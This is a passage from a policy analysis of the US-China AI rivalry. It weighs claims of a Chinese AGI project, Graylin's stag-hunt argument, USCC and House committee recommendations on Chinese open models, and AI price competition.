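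### The argument over an American megaproject

Critics think the story of an AI race with China has been more useful to American companies than accurate about China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives examples from almost a decade of lobbying. It cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was only a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned that the bill would let China take the lead.

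This history is a good reason to ask for evidence when an American company describes a Chinese project. It doesn't show that Chinese developers are slow, because a company can profit from a true warning. The interests involved also don't all favor the same conclusion. Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported research groups whose ideas appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China and AI.

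The critics have a stronger case about Beijing's aims. Chan (2026) told the House select committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not trying to achieve AGI. Transformer found no concerted move to centralise compute, which it considered necessary for a state-led effort. China has since announced a cluster of 100,000 domestic chips, but that is a small share of its total. The rivalry among Chinese developers is a strong objection to the argument that America needs a megaproject because China already has one.

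Graylin goes further, arguing that the United States is playing the wrong game. Graylin compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. America is chasing the stag, artificial superintelligence, by itself, while China collects hares by putting ordinary AI to work in factories and hospitals. The analogy assumes that America cannot build superintelligence alone. Supporters of a megaproject believe that it can, so they would reject the analogy.

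Graylin also disputes a common assumption among American strategists, that the first country to build AGI will gain a lasting advantage. He argues that AI has no finish line and that competitors copy advances quickly, and he points out that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.

The Chinese developers' closeness to their American rivals could support either side of the argument over an American megaproject. If they can match an American advance within a few months, a megaproject might gain only a short lead. But someone who thinks a country with AGI could do something decisive in those months would value even a short lead, whether or not anyone in Beijing was coordinating the competitors. Price wars among Chinese companies have no bearing on which side is right about AGI.

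China's lack of coordination may not last. Beijing controls chip imports and undid the sale of Manus, so it could probably force some developers to pool their work if it became alarmed, and an American crash programme might alarm it. Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the two critics whose essay The Wire China published, calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because acting on it could make it come true. This risk is a reason for caution about a public megaproject, but a weaker one for anyone who expects Beijing to pool its resources anyway.

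### Policies that don't depend on a Chinese AGI plan

The USCC's priorities have changed. Its top recommendation in 2025 was a new federal body to manage economic measures against other countries, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The commission made a similar first-mover argument that year, but mainly about quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's bid to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models.

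*Two Loops* (2026), a working paper by USCC staff, gives a reason to worry about China even if it never builds AGI. Open models take less compute to deploy, so Chinese factories can adopt them widely and produce industrial data that helps improve later systems. According to the paper, controls on the chips used for training may not stop this. Fierce competition among developers would help the process along by making models cheaper.

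The House chairmen's 12 recommendations also concern the use of Chinese models more than a race to AGI. The chairmen would ban the models from federal systems and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and they want American developers to offer a competitive open alternative. They think the open releases are a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state money. Graylin attributes the releases to separate commercial decisions, since Alibaba wanted cloud customers and DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers. DeepSeek's high margins fit Graylin's account, while Zhipu's heavy losses and state shareholders fit the chairmen's better. A hidden flaw in a Chinese model would pose the same risk to an American hospital under either account.

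Whether there is a deliberate strategy matters more for predicting if the supply of free models will last. In November 2026 the USCC reported that China had proposed rules to restrict exports of frontier AI models. If the rules take effect, American companies could lose access to newer versions of the models they rely on, and Chinese developers would lose some of the foreign users they have cut prices to win.

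The competition has begun to affect American developers directly. Liu reported that by the end of August, OpenAI had announced price cuts of 80 per cent for one of its models and 20 per cent for another, and Anthropic had dropped a planned price rise. Both companies need large revenues to fund their research, so a price war that began among Chinese companies could slow American ones, even if no one in Beijing planned it.
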